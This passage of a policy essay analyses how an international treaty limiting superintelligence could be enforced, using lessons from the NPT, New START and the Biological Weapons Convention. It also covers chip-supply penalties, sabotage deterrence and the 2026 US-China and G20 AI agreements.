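North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, after inspectors had found discrepancies in its declarations, and suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspections had given other countries years of warning, but they had no effective response they were willing to use. Willingness to punish can also fade. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel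 that monitored sanctions against North Korea.

An AI treaty should therefore stop the notice period for withdrawal from running while a member is under investigation, and specify in advance what the other members will do with the time. It would also have to restrain the leading powers, whereas the NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian nuclear arsenals, restrained the two leading nuclear powers. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States stopped sharing some of its data in return. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but each knew less about the other's forces. The treaty expired in February 2026.

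### The Biological Weapons Convention: a breach that lasted for years

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

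Even a patient state with a $\delta$ of 0.95 per year would have been deterred only if it expected a response within 13 years, and the defection came after 14. A response would also have been hard to organise. The Soviet Union could veto action in the Security Council, and the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. A threat to resume making them would not have been very convincing.

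The threat to resume AI development is much more credible, because the companies involved want to resume anyway. But secret AI work could be at least as hard to find as a secret laboratory and might produce results in months.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Proposals for an AI treaty borrow from these agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a worldwide ban on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

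Under the institute's draft, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, and only parties may own AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The NPT forbids nuclear states to help others get the bomb, but the institute considers a similar duty too weak for AI because a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Each party must therefore assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence.

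The parties would have to do the punishing themselves, and each might prefer to leave it to the others. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* examines this problem in environmental law. Suppose sanctions against an outsider cost the country imposing them 2 and are worth 1.5 to each of three parties. The sanctions are worth 4.5 to the group, but no party would impose them alone. A party could stand aside and still comply with the draft, which only requires it not to impede the others. If the treaty made the three share the cost equally, each would pay about 0.67 for a benefit of 1.5 and would favor the sanctions.

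The United States or China might gain enough from stopping a smaller country to do it without help. Neither could easily stop the other, so the draft is more convincing as a way to restrain outsiders than to restrain the two countries whose participation it needs most.

### Withholding chips from a violator

States could enforce an AI treaty by restricting the supply of chips, a penalty similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade penalty. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The countries that host such companies could agree to stop supplying any party that broke the treaty.

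This penalty would take effect slowly, because a violator would keep the chips it already had. If other countries' governments made cloud companies cut it off, it would lose the chips it rented there much sooner. The violator could also retaliate. China, for example, refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and has used export controls on them as leverage against the United States.

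The United States already withholds its best chips from China, but not as a penalty for breaking an AI agreement. Suppose a supply of chips is worth 1.5 to a player in each period. If the player loses the chips only by defecting, defection would gain it 1 and lose it 1.5, so it cooperates. If it gets no chips either way, the restriction gives it no reason to cooperate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that, before the September summit, US negotiators kept chip controls out of their proposal for an AI incident channel.

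A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted on the Monday of the week the US and Chinese presidents met. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it also restricts the rented computing power that could have been cut off as a penalty under a treaty. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls.

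The United States could use its restrictions on chip exports to China as a treaty penalty, relaxing them while China kept an agreement and restoring them after a breach. It probably would not want to, because the chips would strengthen its main competitor. The offer may also lose value with time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it may buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was still many years behind.

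### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states might deter each other without a treaty. If one state came close to a decisive lead in AI, rivals could sabotage its project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

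This threat might still work where retaliation comes too late, because the rival would act before the project succeeded. A state that feared permanent defeat would also have a strong reason to carry it out. But the same fear could lead it to attack by mistake. Suppose a state rated the harm from defeat at 100, and the harm from an attack that was sure to work at 10, including the risk of war. It would do better to attack whenever it thought the project had more than a 10 percent chance of producing a decisive lead. Just above that threshold, about nine in ten attacks would hit projects that would have failed anyway.

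The threat of sabotage also requires a visible target. A state could spread its research over many sites, bury its data centres, or make progress through better algorithms that outsiders cannot see. Even successful sabotage may only delay a determined state. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed many more.

An agreement could reduce the risk of mistaken attacks by defining which projects the parties consider intolerable and letting inspectors confirm that other projects are harmless. Threats of sabotage would then be a last resort for enforcing the treaty.

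### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI.

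Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government could explain before China treated the intrusion as an attack. The channel does not require either government to stop any project or let anyone inspect it.

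The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi used the visit to call for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions. Before the next summit, Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help both governments agree on how dangerous a model is without requiring either to limit its own models.

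Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details, while China said AI should always remain under human control.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, but later in the same interview he spoke only of a "major military operation". The narrower wording would not cover a drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military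 AI*). Inspectors would also find it very hard to tell afterwards whether a person or a program had made a decision.

Fearon's model predicts something like this. If states do not think they will be able to monitor an agreement, they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, settle for vague commitments or not negotiate at all. Better verification might therefore make serious bargaining possible and the resulting agreement easier to enforce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

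### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 chairmanship to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

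The G20 includes the United States, China and most of the other main producers of chips and chip-making equipment. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands is represented only through the European Union. The G20 decides by consensus and cannot penalise its members. Burnham could probably get a broad statement of principles more easily than binding limits, but a smaller group could then add obligations. For example, countries that supply chips could promise to sell only to buyers that accept the independent checks. A government that refused inspection would then risk losing access to those chips, a penalty that a statement of principles would not impose.
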